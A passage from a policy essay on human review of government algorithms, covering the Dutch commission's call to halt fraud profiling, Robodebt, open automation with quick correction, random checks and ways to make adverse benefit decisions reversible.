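But institutions can rubber-stamp too. The Netherlands already has a public register of algorithms and a framework of rules for using them. According to *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), a news article for local government from Gemeente.nu, the framework is often unknown and too complex, and register entries are incomplete. The government set up the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a state commission, partly in response to the childcare benefits scandal.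 The commission's *Principes voor profilering* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which Dutch public bodies had classified only 13 of 370 algorithms as high-risk.

The commission also describes how a law can give responsibility for checking to the bodies that need to be checked. The Dutch data protection authority wanted judges to review profiling by partnerships of public bodies, but parliament passed a law that gives the bodies themselves more responsibility for deciding whether their profiling is legal.

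Green's requirement of public approval would make this harder, but it wouldn't necessarily protect unpopular groups. Many voters might have approved a scheme like Robodebt if its supporters had presented it as a way to catch cheats. Somebody needs the power to reject even a popular system on legal grounds. Approval also takes time, and people continue to suffer from the old process's mistakes in the meantime. A long wait is easier to justify for a model that could stop thousands of people's benefits than for software that helps staff pay claims faster.

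### Automating openly

If a rule leaves nothing to judge, an authority could remove the caseworker and disclose that no one reviews the decisions. Lind's benefit depends on a single income figure. Her office could publish the formula and its data sources, tell each claimant which figures it used, and spend its staff time on people who reply that a figure is wrong. For 10,000 claimants, dropping the ten-minute reviews would save about 1,670 hours. If 8% of them disputed a figure, that would allow about two hours for each dispute.

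The office would send Lind both income figures and ask for a recent payslip to establish which is correct. She could upload one that evening, and an official would have to reply within, say, five working days. This would help her far more than a nominal review. European law would still require a legal basis for the automation and a right to human intervention.

Removing the caseworker also removes the caseworker's inconsistencies. Green does not want governments to rely on algorithms alone, but he acknowledges that discretion makes people depend on the judgement and morality of individual officials, who may be biased or arbitrary. He cites research in which algorithms predicted more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. He also lists government algorithms with high error rates or biases against women, minorities and poor people, so an authority can't assume that its own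 system is fairer than a caseworker.

Consistent mistakes are also easier to trace. A program that reads an outdated register makes the same mistake in every affected file, so a database search can find them all, but no search will find the errors of twenty tired caseworkers who each overlook something different.

Robodebt is the hardest case for anyone who favours open automation, because people who failed to reply could receive debts that the agency had never proved. When an office that automates openly has conflicting records and the claimant doesn't answer, an official should find out which record is right before the office refuses a claim or demands money back. The program could still grant claims by itself. That would let through some wrong payments, but these usually do less harm than wrong refusals.

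### Stopping some uses

Amnesty International has called for a ban on discriminatory systems. In May 2026 the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme went further and advised Dutch public bodies to stop all current and planned data-driven profiling. By this it means using data to sort people by shared characteristics or behaviour, often to choose whom to check for fraud. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) described the proposal as a temporary halt, but the commission set no end date. Before resuming, the government would have to show that profiling is necessary and proportionate and that the profile does not discriminate, directly or indirectly. The commission also wants a central supervisor to test profiles before use.

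A ban on discriminatory systems doesn't settle who bears the burden of proof. The commission puts it on the government, which seems right when people don't know that a profile exists.

One of the commission's arguments is about people who fit several profiles at once. Each agency judges only its own profile and may find it proportionate, without knowing how often other agencies check the same people. Suppose five agencies each check 5% of people a year at random. If the checks are independent, a person's chance of facing at least one is

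1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

If all five profiles give one group a 20% chance of a check, the figure for that group is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

A caseworker reviewing a single file cannot detect this.

The commission recommends random checks, or checks on everyone, as alternatives to profiling. Random checks find fewer breaches than a profile that works at all. With the figures used earlier for Rotterdam, they would find 10 breaches in 100 investigations instead of 15. But the city would spread its investigations evenly across the population and learn how common breaches are. The commission adds that profiling could make compliance worse, because people who don't fit the profile may expect fewer checks and take more risks.

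Checking everyone is reasonable if it means asking for one document, but not if it means visiting the homes of 30,000 welfare recipients. If the check relies on a faulty method such as averaging, applying it to everyone only produces more false accusations.

The Dutch interior ministry defends risk selection as a way to make good use of limited staff. Its letter to parliament of 12 June, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (Ministerie van BZK, 2026), calls such tools essential to the quality and speed of service at organisations that handle very large numbers of files. This is a serious argument, because people with straightforward claims might wait longer without them.

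The ministry is less convincing when it says there is always meaningful human intervention between a selection and a decision. It relies on a study in which public bodies reported that an employee always examines the file before deciding. Caseworkers in the childcare benefits system also examined the file, but they did not know why the model had sent it to them. The ministry also says the study's findings cannot be generalised. It acknowledges that these bodies did not mention the selection in their decisions and had taken only first steps towards testing for discrimination.

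The government has not accepted or rejected the commission's proposal as a whole. On 10 June, Beckerman asked it to carry out the recommendations (*Motie van het lid Beckerman*, 2026). In the debate, the interior minister called the motion premature but said the government took the warnings extremely seriously (Tweede Kamer, *Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten*). He wrote in July that the reply would form part of the response to the commission's final report, and that he could not yet say when it would come (Ministerie van BZK, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2026). The planning of that response was still a topic in mid-October (Ministerie van BZK, *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme oktober 2026*, 2026).

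The case for a halt is strongest when an agency uses personal characteristics to select people for intrusive checks. It is weaker when a program flags files with conflicting income figures, because the caseworker then has something specific to resolve. A halt would need a clear line between these two kinds of selection, and the ministry says public bodies already find it hard to tell risk profiling from ordinary selection.

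### Choosing an arrangement for each decision

| Decision | Suitable arrangement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A benefit set by a clear formula, where the records agree | Open automation with quick correction | Officials have nothing left to judge |
| A refusal or debt based on conflicting records | A reviewer who can contact the person | One phone call may show which record is right |
| A claim of "exceptional hardship", or a report about a child in danger | A reviewer who forms a view first and consults the system afterwards | The most important fact may not fit any field |
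| Funding levels in a large care programme | Approval and monitoring of the whole system, with an override for individual cases | A badly chosen weight affects thousands of people, but some cases will always be unusual |
| Selection for intrusive fraud checks using personal characteristics | Random checks, unless the agency proves that its profile is fair and works better | A reviewer who sees one file can't tell whether the selection is fair |
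| Debts calculated by an unlawful method | None, because the agency should stop | A careful reviewer would apply the same method |

One programme may need several of these arrangements. Lind's office could pay most claims automatically, send claims with conflicting records to a caseworker, and stop using the fraud score until it had tested the model. Australia's override bill would help an aged care applicant whose needs are unusual, but the department would still have to monitor the algorithm's weights.

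### Making decisions reversible

Some mistakes will get through under any system, so the authority needs a way to find and undo them. The simplest precaution is to delay the effect of an adverse decision. Lind's office could send its refusal as a proposal and wait two weeks before making it final. If the applicant was already receiving the benefit, the office would keep paying it during that time.

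A new claimant needs a provisional payment, which is more expensive. Suppose the office refuses 1,000 claims in a month and 100 of those refusals are wrong. Paying all 1,000 claimants €300 while they respond would cost €300,000, and €270,000 of that would go to people who were not entitled to it. Recovering that money could push some of them into debt. If all 100 wrong refusals were among 200 claims with conflicting records, the office could limit the payments to those claims and spend €60,000.

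The office should also log the inputs to each decision and their dates, the program version, and what the caseworker saw and changed. It could then rerun an old decision to see what went wrong. Staff in the Dutch recovery operation could not do this and had to go through parents' histories one at a time.

Keeping logs also has risks, because an old fraud score could prejudice officials against someone years later. In the Dutch study, public bodies said they neither kept nor shared their risk selections, and the Ministerie van BZK considers this an important protection. But if a profile later turned out to be discriminatory, those bodies could not find the people it had selected. A sensible compromise would be a log that caseworkers cannot open and that the authority deletes after a fixed period.

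With good logs, one person's complaint can lead to a correction for everyone affected. Once Lind had proved that the tax register was out of date, her office could search for every refusal based on an equally old figure. It could recalculate those it had enough evidence to settle and ask the other claimants for a payslip. It would also have to cancel whatever followed from the refusals, such as fraud flags and deductions from other benefits, and inform any agency that had received the wrong result.

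An agency that loses a case because of its method may not search for similar cases voluntarily, as Robodebt showed. A law could require it to do so by a deadline and publish what it finds.

Before an authority takes a step that could lead to an eviction or a fraud investigator's visit to someone's home, an official should contact the person and check the facts behind the decision, because no log or search can undo either event.
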